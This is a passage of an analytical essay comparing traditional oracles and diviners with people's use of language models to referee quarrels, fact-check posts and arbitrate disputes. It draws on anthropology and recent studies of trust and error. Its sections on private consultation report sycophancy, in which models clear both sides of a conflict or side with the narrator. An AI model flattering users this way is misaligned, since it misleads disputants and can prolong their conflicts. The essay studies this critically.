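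A high pass rate has other explanations. The historian Peter Brown argued in 1975 that the ordeal was slow and ambiguous enough for a community to reach a consensus about the accused. On that view, the people inspecting the bandaged hand saw in it what the neighborhood had already decided, much like the Ndembu diviner's clients. In both accounts ordeals could end a case, but the accounts differ on whether the people acquitted were the innocent ones. We can't tell from the verdicts without independent evidence of who was guilty.

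### Who pays for a wrong verdict

When the charge is witchcraft, every conviction is wrong about what caused the harm, even when it restores peace. The accused suffers for the mistake, and the procedure limits who can be accused. Among the Shona, the senior man collects tokens from the women of the village, so the diviner has no token of his to return and cannot accuse him. A woman named by two diviners loses her marriage and her home, while her husband's relatives regain their calm. Among the Ndembu, the verdict is likely to go against someone the majority already dislikes.

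A count of settled disputes would record all these cases as successes. It would also leave out people who gave up a good claim because they expected the oracle to favor someone else. Any test of language models has the same problem. If fewer people are still arguing after a consultation, the weaker party may have stopped trying.

### What to expect from a language model

The four conditions lead to two predictions. If each side consults a model privately, the dispute will harden, because each can choose the model, word the question and ask again, and sycophantic answers will tend to favor whoever is asking. This prediction is wrong if two people who consult models separately end up no further apart than two who consult nobody. If both sides accept one model beforehand, under fixed rules, its verdict may settle the dispute. That prediction is wrong if as many disputes stay unresolved with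 a jointly accepted model as without one.

People already use language models under very different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the model | Who words the question | Asking again | What has evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partner asks about a quarrel | That partner | That partner | Free and unlimited | The model's verdicts and the asker's attitudes |
| A couple shares a group chat | Whoever opens it | Either partner | Free and unlimited | Press accounts only |
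| A user on X asks Grok about a post | The platform supplies it and the user calls it in | That user | Anyone can ask again | Verdicts, accuracy and reactions |
| Mediation experiment | The researchers | Both disputants put their case | No verdict to appeal | Emotions and joint gains |
| AI arbitrator | Both parties | Both submit documents | Limited legal challenge | Promised savings in time and cost |

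### When each side asks alone

The most relevant measurement of private consultation comes from Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They took 1,000 conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame, and paired each with a version told from the other person's side. In every case, the community had cleared the original poster. Four models had to answer each version with only "at fault" or "not at fault", and Klem and Peters counted how often a model cleared both sides.

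DeepSeek cleared both sides in 43 percent of conflicts in the public app and in 82.3 percent through the API, the programming interface that developers connect to. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app than through the API. Most earlier tests of sycophancy used the API, so they may misjudge what a quarreling couple would get. When researchers repeated the same question in three fresh app conversations, the outcome for a conflict was the same 91 percent of the time, so the rate mostly reflects how the models respond to each teller rather than luck.

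With the invented payoffs above, such a rate matters a great deal. Suppose that both neighbors follow their private advice, that the model clears both in a share m of quarrels, and that otherwise it tells exactly one of them to give way. Each then averages

−2m + 2(1 − m) = 2 − 4m

This is better than the 1 point they get without advice only if m is below one quarter. At 43 percent, private advice leaves both worse off than no advice. The calculation assumes that people follow the model's advice and do not guess that the other side has heard the same thing. The forced choice also overstates the problem somewhat, since in some quarrels nobody is much to blame and the models were not given that option.

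A much smaller test, *What Did They Mean?* (2026), varied who narrated an ambiguous situation. In stories about a teacher and a student, models aligned with the narrator in 4 of 9 first-person versions and in none of the 9 third-person ones. Two people in a quarrel could therefore describe it as one between A and B without saying which of them is typing, a modest version of the Athenian jugs. In the same test, 63 of 72 answers used cautious words such as "maybe" but were still built entirely around one interpretation, so a reader may miss how firmly the model has taken a side.

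It is less clear whether private agreement makes the people themselves less open to the other side. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the approving model that made people surer of themselves was also less likely than the disapproving one to mention the other person or that person's point of view. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeing model with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with the agreeing model did not make participants blame the other person more or reduce their ability or willingness to take that person's perspective.

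The comparison with a neutral model is a closer test of the prediction, and the result goes against it. Private consultation could still prolong a quarrel less directly. In another experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who had talked to the agreeing model felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough, and expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort. The effects were small, but they could matter because a friend who knows both parties is the person most likely to supply the other side of the story.

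All these experiments followed one side of a conflict. A proper test would recruit pairs in a real dispute, give some pairs separate chats, some a shared chat and some no model, and record whether they reach an agreement and whether it lasts.

### Couples who share the chatbot

Journalists have described couples who consult a model during an argument. In a case Maggie Harrison Dupré reported for Futurism, quoted in Willison (2025), a woman asked ChatGPT's voice mode leading questions about her marriage while driving with her wife and their young children. The answers, spoken aloud in front of the children, were harshly critical of the wife. She heard them, but she had not agreed to the source and had no say in the questions. Without those conditions, the public consultation became a way to attack her.

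Nick Sadler used a fairer arrangement when he and his wife disagreed about whether she could plan a short visit with friends for a Saturday he wanted to keep free. According to Volpe's *The couples using ChatGPT as their therapist*, he opened a ChatGPT group chat, which lets more than one person talk to the model. Both partners can correct the account there, although the one who opens the chat still frames the problem.

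In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), the writer alone controlled the prompts but used them to examine their own part in a dispute. After telling ChatGPT to avoid language that cast blame, the writer pasted in a message from a partner, David, who felt accused of not listening, and asked, "What's missing on my end?" The reply led the writer to notice how much David had been doing at home. Someone consulting a model privately can evidently use it to challenge their own side, but they have to want to, which is rare in the middle of a quarrel.

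These stories were selected, so they cannot show how often a chatbot helps. Tests on models give some reason to doubt that a shared chat is neutral. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from two personas of equal authority. The answers followed one persona and dropped the other in 45 percent of cases, compromised in 30 percent, treated the two separately in 23 percent and refused in 2 percent. Across all pairs, a persona's position in the prompt made little difference, but within each pair the models favored one persona. In ordinary answers, the models rarely mentioned that the instructions conflicted. A couple could therefore receive an answer that favors one partner but looks like a neutral suggestion.

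The choice of model can matter as much as the wording. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) describes an interpersonal dispute in which Gemini recommended legal advice and physical separation, Llama encouraged one party to see the other's perspective, and Claude and Qwen avoided the dispute and offered guidance on protection and counseling. A partner who has used several models may know which one to suggest to get the answer they want.

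### Grok as a public referee

On X (formerly Twitter), users can tag the language model Grok in a conversation, and it answers publicly. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 such exchanges from spring 2025. Almost 80 percent of the requests were replies in an existing thread. About 18 percent asked Grok to verify something, and another 12.5 percent fell into a "debate" category that includes questions such as "Who is right?" *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) also found that users often ask Grok to arbitrate political disputes.

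The person who tags Grok chooses the moment and the question, but the question is usually too short to be very slanted. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from early 2026 containing phrases such as "is this true". Where Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on a post, it rated 51.4 percent of the posts true. If most people who ask doubt the post, about half of these verdicts contradict the person asking, which would not happen if Grok were purely sycophantic.

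Some users who tag Grok don't want a ruling. An automated classifier labeled 24.4 percent of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted. People who disagree with a ruling against them also often have little to check, because only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, while 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches.

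The two sides also do not accept the same model as referee. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined 1.67 million requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival model that also answered on X. People who asked Grok to check facts leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. When both models rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one called it true and the other false. A user who gets an unfavorable answer from one model therefore has some chance of getting a favorable one from the other. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from the models made beliefs more accurate, but reactions to Grok's split along party lines once participants knew that Grok had written them.

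Grok is more accurate than these disagreements might suggest. Wack and Warren cite a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok's verdict matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. A referee can be nearly as reliable as the available experts and still fail to settle a dispute if those experts often disagree and the loser never agreed to accept the verdict.

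*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. Within a day, 36 of the 50 people who corrected a false claim in their own words had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who corrected it through Grok. We would expect this if detachment protects the corrector, since nobody can accuse them of inventing a verdict that came from Grok.

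The comparison is weaker than it looks. The Grok group included people who had only asked whether the claim was true, which is milder than calling it false. The sample also included only corrections that had received a reply, and when someone tagged Grok, that reply may have come from Grok. Some of these corrections may have escaped attack because no human answered them. People who tag Grok may also be less combative to begin with.

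A lack of replies is equally hard to interpret. Migliarini and colleagues estimate that Grok's posts draw 37.5 percent fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversations. Readers may have accepted Grok's answer, or they may have ignored it and kept arguing with each other. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's answers typically reach small audiences, which favors the second explanation and means the answers are less public than they appear. None of these studies recorded whether the people in a dispute came to agree.

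### Mediators and arbitrators

A mediator helps the parties reach their own agreement, while an arbitrator decides for them. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) put human and AI mediators into simulated disputes between a buyer and a seller. Each buyer and seller divided 100 points among the issues to show which mattered most. Human and AI mediators had the same written instructions and could see both parties' preferences before deciding whether to step in. About one in five earlier disputes of this kind without a mediator ended in deadlock.

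In this arrangement, each side tells the model what it wants, which doesn't happen when one person consults a chatbot privately. If the buyer cares mostly about a refund and the seller about an apology, a mediator who knows both can suggest a trade that neither would have risked proposing. Oracles rarely settle disputes this way, because it uses information about both sides and doesn't require a loser. But strangers playing roles have no shared history and no relatives watching.

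*CC-Mediation* (2026), which evaluates models as mediators between people from different cultures, warns that a statement coded as acceptance may reflect a wish to save face or avoid conflict. Researchers would need to follow up weeks later to learn whether the dispute had ended.

A commercial arrangement comes closest to the second part of the prediction. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* announced a model that drafts decisions in two-party construction disputes using only written documents. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that both parties must opt in, either in their original contract or after the dispute arises.

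According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the model first summarizes the case, and both parties can comment on the summary before it affects the outcome. This addresses the problem of wording, since the model doesn't rely on only one side's account. A human arbitrator then reviews the summary, the comments and the reasoning, and certifies the award. Under US law, courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, so the loser cannot simply ask for another decision.

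In principle, this arrangement meets all the conditions except publicity, and a binding award makes up for that because a court will enforce it. Enforcement also makes the arrangement a poor test of whether people accept a model's verdict, since a losing builder has to pay either way. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association says cases will take 30 to 45 days, down from 60 to 75. But the AI arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026. Quinn Emanuel attributes this partly to the need for both parties to consent. That consent would give a verdict its authority, but people already in a dispute seldom agree on who should settle it.

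A human arbitrator's signature on an award may matter more than the model used to draft it. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party asked a court to decide whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has handed over his role, and whether that affects the award. If losing parties can raise this objection, they have a new way to reopen a case. The association reduces this risk by telling both parties about the model in advance.

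The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which applies the same reasoning to one party's submission and gives a non-binding forecast of the outcome. The association hopes that trying the simulator will make companies less wary of the AI arbitrator. But a contractor who submits only favorable documents may get a favorable forecast and refuse a reasonable settlement. The association could test both parts of the prediction by comparing settlement rates after one party runs a simulation alone with those after both parties run one together.

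## Why wrong answers do not discredit the source

Suppose a contractor turns down a settlement because of the Resolution Simulator's forecast and then loses the case. He can decide that the simulator is unreliable, or that he should have uploaded all his documents. The second explanation may well be right, but it also lets him trust the next forecast as much as he trusted the first.

Anthropologists use the term "secondary elaboration" for an explanation of a failed verdict that leaves trust in the oracle intact. Azande knew that the poison oracle sometimes gave wrong verdicts, and Hong lists the causes that Evans-Pritchard heard from them: someone had gathered the wrong variety of poison or broken a taboo, the poison was too old, or angry ghosts or a sorcerer had interfered. Azande also put questions to termites, and *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) notes that they might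 explain a wrong answer by saying the insects were hungry and had ignored the question.

In all these explanations, the error comes from something other than the oracle's power to know. Some even strengthen the beliefs around it. If witchcraft spoiled the poison, the wrong verdict is one more sign of witches, which are a main reason for consulting an oracle. Evans-Pritchard also observed that Azande had such explanations ready before anything went wrong. Likewise, they might think a witch doctor whose cure failed was a fraud, but nobody concluded that witch doctors in general had no power.

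The Dinka of South Sudan, like the Azande, had ways to explain failure. When a sacrifice brought no result, they might say that Divinity had refused it, or that they had misidentified the spirit causing the trouble and so sacrificed to the wrong one. The second explanation resembles how people now blame a language model's wrong answer on a badly written prompt.

### Scientists make excuses too

Horton (1967), in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*, argued that African religious thinking and modern science have much the same aims, to explain and predict events. He thought they differed in how people respond to a failed prediction. In traditional cultures, he wrote, people are reluctant to register repeated failures and attack the beliefs involved, and instead excuse each failure as it comes. He thought scientists were far readier to attack an established theory.

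Horton traced the difference to whether people know of any alternative to their own system of ideas. People who know of none cannot give theirs up without feeling that the world has lost its order. He quoted an Ijo man in Nigeria who, when a missionary told him to throw away his old gods, asked whether the missionary's God wanted them to climb a tall palm tree and then let go.

*Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* objects to Horton's assumption that anyone who felt secure enough would test general beliefs against events. The paper argues that an experiment makes sense only if hidden causes act with mechanical regularity, and a god who may refuse a sacrifice does not act that way. Language models fall in between. Most generate words partly at random, so the same request can produce a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. One error therefore shows little, but the error rate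 over many similar requests can be stable enough to measure, which makes it a fair basis for distrust.

A second objection is that scientists also protect their theories. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity required. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Hong uses this case to show that explaining away a failure can be good reasoning. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, so astronomers proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan, and searched for it for decades without success. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the orbit without one. In both cases astronomers knew where to look for the planet, so observations could show either proposal to be wrong.

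Hong also draws on the psychologist Samuel Gershman, who analyzed such excuses with Bayesian probability, the standard mathematics for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Gershman's analysis implies that an excuse can take most of the blame for a failure, but the main belief should still weaken a little each time.

Some invented numbers show how this works. A man is 95 percent sure that the poison oracle works. He believes that a working oracle is always right if the poison is good and right half the time if it is bad, and that one batch in five is bad. A working oracle would then be wrong 10 percent of the time, and a useless one 50 percent. After one wrong verdict, his belief that the oracle works should be

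(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 0.79

His suspicion that the batch was bad rises much more, from 20 to 83 percent, so he reasons correctly when he mainly blames the poison. But if he uses a fresh batch each time and remembers every verdict, the failures accumulate as evidence against the oracle.

| Verdicts he remembers | His belief that the oracle works |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1 wrong | 79% |
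| 4 right, 4 wrong | 24% |
| 4 right, 3 wrong | 61% |
| 4 right, 2 wrong | 89% |

The last three rows describe the same useless oracle, which was right four times out of eight. If the man forgets two of its four mistakes, he remains nearly as confident as he was at the start. Blaming the mistakes on bad poison only slows his loss of trust.

He could also keep believing in the oracle by deciding that bad poison is more common than he thought. But if every batch were bad, a working oracle would be wrong as often as a useless one, so no series of verdicts could count against it, and he would have no reason to consult it.

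It is useful to distinguish people who keep count of failures from those who don't. Medical researchers run controlled trials and pool the results, which makes failed treatments harder to forget. Hong points out that scientists also become unreliable when such safeguards weaken, for example when they test many hypotheses and publish only the ones that succeed. Horton remarked that no scientist had ever bothered to test magic before rejecting it.

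### Prophecies with a date

Followers cannot easily forget a failed prophecy if everyone knew the date. The Millerites, a religious movement in nineteenth-century America, expected the world to end on a particular day. When it did not, many left, but others reinterpreted the prophecy and went on to form the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Hong adds that historians have attributed the decline of a Ghost Dance movement among the Cherokee partly to failed predictions, including one that a hailstorm would destroy the earth.

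The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Leon Festinger and his colleagues, who studied a small American group that expected a great flood and a rescue by aliens. They reported in 1956 that when the flood did not come, a core of members tried harder to win converts. Thomas Kelly disputes this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), arguing from archival records that the group broke up and stopped recruiting.

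Failed verdicts can therefore destroy trust when they are public and dated, but most consultations are neither. In *When Rituals Fail* (2025), Hong argues that, contrary to much anthropological writing, individuals do revise their beliefs after a ritual fails, but their doubts rarely accumulate across a community. People forget failures or keep quiet about them, and someone with private doubts may assume that everyone else still believes.

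### How a population can overrate an oracle

Hong and Henrich built a computer simulation of how such a community learns. Each simulated person's belief about a practice is a beta distribution, which is a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers determine its shape: *a* is the weight of evidence in favor of the practice, and *b* is the weight against it. The person's average estimate of the success rate is

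a / (a + b)

Someone who starts with a = 1 and b = 1, then learns of one success and three failures, ends with an estimate of 2/6, or one in three.

The simulated people learn from their own experience, from what others report, and from seeing whether others use the practice, but they do not check whether it does better than chance. This is realistic, since many illnesses pass on their own and a person who has just made a sacrifice will tend to credit the sacrifice. Similarly, Hong found that many Nuosu with little schooling thought a diviner who correctly predicted the sex of half the unborn babies had mediocre to good ability.

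In one set of runs, the practice succeeded 10 percent of the time and nobody hid failures. Hong and Henrich varied people's starting value of *a*, which represents how plausible the practice seems to them before they see any evidence.

| Starting value of a | Average belief in the population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.34 |

A rough calculation by hand gives similar figures. Suppose three people all start with b = 1 and learn of 60 cases, 6 of them successes. If their starting values of *a* are 1, 10 and 20, their final estimates are 7/62, 16/71 and 26/81, or about 0.11, 0.23 and 0.32. After 600 cases at the same success rate, even the most trusting of them would come down to 0.13. The simulated population as a whole never comes down this far, because each new generation starts again with the original prior.

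Watching other people can also mislead, because a neighbor can see that someone uses a practice but not how much they doubt it. In the simulation, people use the practice when their belief in it, multiplied by the benefit of success, exceeds the cost. If the benefit is 20 times the cost, a belief of just over 5 percent is enough. Watching others had a small effect on belief in the runs that isolated it. With a true success rate of 0.10, average belief was 0.09 when the benefit was 5 times the cost, 0.15 at 10 times and 0.14 at 20 times.

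The simulation shows that people can learn from evidence and still overrate a practice. It doesn't show how often they do, because Hong and Henrich chose the starting beliefs rather than measuring them in a real population.

### Failures that nobody reports

Hong and Henrich also simulated people who report their successes but hide some of their failures. The article's text describes three conditions, in which people hide none, 30 percent or 60 percent of their failures, and belief is closest to the truth when they hide none. The figure caption doesn't match the text. It gives two different average beliefs for a condition with no hidden failures and never mentions 30 or 60 percent, so its averages are unusable.

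The direct effect of underreporting is easy to calculate without the simulation. Let *r* be the true success rate and *u* the share of failures that go unreported. If people report every success, then among the cases that others hear about,

apparent success = r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − u))

| True success rate | Apparent rate, 30% of failures unreported | Apparent rate, 60% of failures unreported |
|---|---|---|
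| 10% | 14% | 22% |
| 50% | 59% | 71% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

Historical records from China suggest that the bias can be much larger. Hong and a colleague collected reports of attempts to predict a baby's sex, in sources from oracle bones to local gazetteers. The reported success rate was about 90 percent, while guessing would give about 50 percent. If the methods were no better than guessing and the reports were true, the formula implies that eight in nine failures are missing from the records. Some of the successes may have been invented, in which case fewer failures are missing.

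The bottom row of the table matters most for language models. A source that is right 90 percent of the time gains only six points of apparent accuracy, but this cuts its apparent error rate by more than half, from 10 percent to about 4 percent. Someone who would check every answer if one in ten were wrong might reasonably stop checking if they believed only one in 23 was.

Reporting bias could also make a model seem less accurate than it is. People rarely tell a friend that a chatbot correctly converted ounces to grams, but they do pass on ridiculous mistakes. Suppose they mention 20 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, about 18 percent of the answers others hear about would be wrong. Hong notes that people give extra weight to bad news in some settings, and asks how this fits with their preference for reporting successful divinations.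 For language models, the answer probably depends on the question. People may enjoy retelling a comic blunder but prefer not to mention that they followed bad advice about a lease.

### Blaming the prompt

If secondary elaboration works for language models as it does for oracles, people who notice a wrong answer will blame their prompt, the model version or their own lack of skill, and will trust the next answer almost as much as before. The prediction is wrong if people who notice errors lower their trust about as much as the errors warrant, or stop asking a model that kind of question.

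In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied people who use the language model DeepSeek to tell fortunes. They collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments about the practice from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform often compared to Instagram, and interviewed 26 users and 6 professional diviners. Many of the users asked DeepSeek to apply *Bazi*, a Chinese system that reads a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of birth.

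About 42.8 percent of the posts and comments expressed belief in DeepSeek's readings, 17.8 percent expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. These are shares of messages, not of people, and skeptics are unlikely to read such posts. Another language model classified the messages, and its agreement with human coders on a sample of 224 comments was only moderate to substantial. Some of the disbelief came from professional fortune-tellers, who joined the threads to say that DeepSeek had been useless and that a human master had got everything right.

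When users found a mistake, many treated it as a problem of technique. Between 10 and 25 percent of messages on most topics asked for a prompt, offered one or discussed how to word one. After one user complained of vague lottery predictions, another advised them to keep correcting the model. A third user thought it unrealistic to ask for the winning numbers and suggested asking for combinations of numbers instead. Li and colleagues name "incorrect prompts" as one of the excuses that kept failures from discrediting the practice. One commenter blamed the version, suggesting that DeepSeek had learned only a few of the formulas of fortune-telling so far and would match most masters once it had learned them all.

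Other users blamed DeepSeek itself. A *Bazi* reading begins with a chart calculated from the birth time, and the model often got the chart wrong. One user complained that anybody with a little knowledge could see the error, and that promoting AI readings would mislead people without that knowledge. This is a classic secondary elaboration, but it protects *Bazi* rather than the model. Users can dismiss the model as clients can dismiss an incompetent diviner, without doubting divination. Professional diviners defended divination in the same way when they said that AI lacks "spiritual power", an explanation that also protects their income.

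So the study supports the prediction only in part. Blaming the prompt for a wrong answer preserves trust in the model, but users who blame the model can keep trusting only the fortune-telling system. Li and colleagues did not count how often users blamed each, or follow individual users to see whether they came back after a mistake. Some users did lose faith, including one who wrote that it was already April 8 and the job offer DeepSeek had predicted by April 7 had not come. Others stopped believing when they got different answers to the same question.

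Some readings needed no excuse because they could hardly be wrong. One interviewee called DeepSeek's tarot readings "incredibly accurate" because of her boyfriend's experience. He lived abroad, drove a little carelessly, and kept asking whether he had been caught. Sometimes the answer was that the police might have seen him but could not be bothered to write a ticket. If no ticket came, both this answer and the simpler one that he was fine would seem right.

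### When people watch a machine make mistakes

Outside divination, experiments have found that people sharply lose trust in a source after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them for accuracy. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Excusing the model's mistakes, as the Azande excuse an oracle's, would have helped them, because the model was still the better choice.

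In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues found something similar using a betting game. A few confident wrong answers damaged players' trust in an AI system, and the trust recovered very slowly.

These results go against the prediction, at least for the situations they cover. In both, people learned promptly that the machine was wrong, and the error affected their earnings. They also had little else to blame, because people forecasting with a fixed statistical model can't attribute its errors to how they phrased a question.

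A later experiment, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), suggests that this last difference may matter. People were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A prompt gives the user far more influence over the result than such small adjustments do. It may also give the user a share of the blame, though the experiment did not test this.

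To test directly whether secondary elaboration protects trust in language models, researchers could show every participant the same wrong answer from a model. Half the participants would write their own prompt, and half would press a button that sends a prepared one. The wording could not have caused the error, because the researchers would fix the answer in advance. If secondary elaboration protects trust, people who wrote their own prompts will blame the wording more and lose less trust. If both groups lose the same amount of trust, the freedom to rephrase a question isn't why people keep using models.

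### When the excuse is true

Unlike a ghost's anger, a bad prompt can cause a wrong answer. For example, the advice to ask a model rather than tell it comes from tests by Dubois and colleagues that could have shown the wording made no difference. This makes the advice more like the search for Neptune, which could have failed, than the complaint that the oracle's poison was old.

Most people who rewrite a prompt run a weaker test. They get a wrong answer, change the wording, get a right one and conclude that the wording was at fault. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time on some kind of question, whatever the wording, and that each attempt is independent. Then 60 percent of rewrites after an error will appear to fix the problem, even though the new wording made no difference. The user will collect favorite phrases and may share them with others, as the users of Xiaohongshu did.

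To find out whether the new wording helps, the user has to try both versions on fresh questions with known answers. If one prompt is right 60 percent of the time and the other 75 percent, chance could easily hide the difference with 20 questions per prompt, but probably not with 200. Few people will run this test before asking a medical question, but a company that gives a model to thousands of employees could run it for them.

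"Use the newer model" is also often good advice, because models have improved quickly, as the drop in sycophancy between two versions of Claude suggests. It becomes an excuse when people use it to discard everything they learned about the old version without testing the new one.

Hong and Henrich's formula shows how starting over with each new version of a model can keep a person's estimate of its accuracy too high. Suppose someone begins with a = 19 and b = 1, and so expects a model to be right 95 percent of the time, when it is actually right 80 percent of the time. After 20 answers, 4 of them wrong, the estimate is 35/40, or 87.5 percent. After 100 answers, it would be 99/120, or 82.5 percent. But if a new version arrives every 20 answers and the person starts from scratch each time, the estimate never settles below 87.5 percent. Starting over is reasonable only if the new version has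 few of the old one's weaknesses. In the simulation, each generation's return to the original prior has the same effect.

Companies explain failures as well, and outsiders can sometimes check the explanation. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The test found that 14 percent of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers. If that were the main cause, Claude should have done clearly better on the ordinary website, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results there.

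### Errors that nobody discovers

An asker needs an excuse only after noticing a mistake. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot may find out at the polling place, or may decide not to vote and never find out. Such errors do more for a source's reputation than unreported failures do, because the asker counts them as successes. If *d* is the share of wrong answers that askers discover, then

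apparent success = 1 − (1 − r)d

With 14 percent of answers wrong, and one in ten of those errors discovered, users would notice a mistake in 1.4 percent of answers. The one in ten is a guess, and the true share might be much higher in an election that many people are watching. A source that is right only 10 percent of the time seems to be right 22 percent of the time if people hide 60 percent of its failures, and 64 percent of the time if they mistake those same failures for successes.

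Wrong answers are much easier to discover for some questions than for others. When a model writes code that crashes, the programmer sees the mistake within seconds, and can learn fairly quickly which tasks the model handles badly. The poison oracle's verdicts on secret adultery were much harder to check, since the people who knew the truth had good reason to deny it. Many of the personal questions that Cheng and colleagues studied are more like the questions about adultery. Someone who asks a model what a friend meant by a text message, and then stops replying to the friend, may never learn that the model misread it.

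## How people check an oracle and what the checks miss

People who use oracles are not simply credulous. They often test an oracle even when they never find out whether its verdict was right. Hong quotes a Nupe diviner in Nigeria who defended his habit of casting strings of shells more than once: "when you are told something important once only, do you believe it?"

### Four ways to test an oracle

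The Nupe diviner checked an answer by repeating the divination. S. F. Nadel, the anthropologist who recorded his explanation, suspected that the diviner might only have wanted an easier pattern to read. Even so, the diviner evidently expected clients to care whether a second reading gave the same answer. Generals in ancient Greece and China also repeated their divinations before battle. If the rites had served only to raise morale, a general who already had a good omen would have had no reason to risk a bad one.

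People can also keep trusting an oracle when repeated tests give inconsistent answers. Hong and Henrich mention the Santal of South Asia, who planted twigs to find out where a witch lived. When different rounds gave different answers, people suspected that the witch was hiding the location.

Azande checked the poison oracle's answer by reversing the question for a second fowl. In Evans-Pritchard's example, the first fowl has died, which suggests the suspect is guilty, so the asker tells the poison to spare the second fowl if that answer was true. The guilty verdict stands only if the second fowl lives. If both fowls die, the poison may be too strong, and if both live, it may be too weak.

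Among the Yi, a client who doubts one diviner's answer can take it to a second diviner who uses a different method. The first diviner reads the bubbles around an egg yolk and names an animal to sacrifice. The second asks whether that animal will appease the spirit, burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks. If the cracks are unfavorable, the client repeats the process until a favorable sign appears. This check can change which animal the client sacrifices, but it cannot show that no sacrifice will help.

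People also test an oracle by asking questions they can already answer. The Mambila of Cameroon and Nigeria consult a spider that answers by moving marked leaves. A diviner tests the spider by asking "Am I here?" or whether he will eat porridge that day, and discards it if it gets the answer wrong. But the right answer to both questions is normally yes, so a spider that always answered yes would pass.

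Clients test human diviners in a similar way, by withholding facts as Charles did with Juma. Some diviners do impressively well. Hong cites a Chinese client whose diviner told him he had broken his elbow at age five. The client didn't remember this, but his mother confirmed it. Still, a diviner who passes this kind of test may be unable to predict what will happen to the client.

### What the Zande test removes

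Suppose that each fowl dies with probability q, whatever the question. A valid verdict needs one death and one survival:

P(guilty) = q(1 − q)

P(innocent) = (1 − q)q

P(valid verdict) = 2q(1 − q)

If q is 0.5, half of all tests give a valid verdict. If the poison is so strong that q is 0.9, only 18 percent do. A man who kept testing until he got a valid verdict would use four fowls on average in the first case and about eleven in the second. But for any q strictly between 0 and 1, a valid verdict is equally likely to be guilt or innocence.

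In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann described the same method for getting fair results from a biased coin. You toss the coin twice, start over if the two tosses match, and otherwise use the first one. The Zande test likewise removes the bias of strong or weak poison, so the two possible verdicts are equally likely.

Even this fairness requires both fowls to have the same chance of dying. If the operator gives the first fowl a larger dose, so that it has a 70 percent chance of dying while the second has a 50 percent chance, then 70 percent of valid verdicts will be guilty.

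The test would be much more useful with a source that had some information. If each answer were right 70 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, a valid verdict would be right with probability

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84

If each answer is right 50 percent of the time, the same formula gives 0.50. Requiring two answers to agree can make good use of information a source already has, but it cannot add any. It also helps less when the same cause can make both answers wrong.

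### What agreement should do to confidence

Yi and Wa villagers told Hong and Henrich that they feel surer of a diagnosis when different diviners give the same one, and are then more likely to make the sacrifice. If people treat language models the same way, agreement between answers will raise their confidence even when it is weak evidence that the answers are right. The prediction fails if people are no more likely to follow an answer after seeing other answers that agree with it, or if agreement influences them only when agreeing answers are right more often.

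To test this, we first need to know how much information the agreement carries.

### Asking the same model again

A model's answers can vary between attempts, so a user can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Self-consistency is the share of answers that match the most common one. Low self-consistency can show that an answer is a guess, as it did for the DeepSeek users who got different fortunes from the same question.

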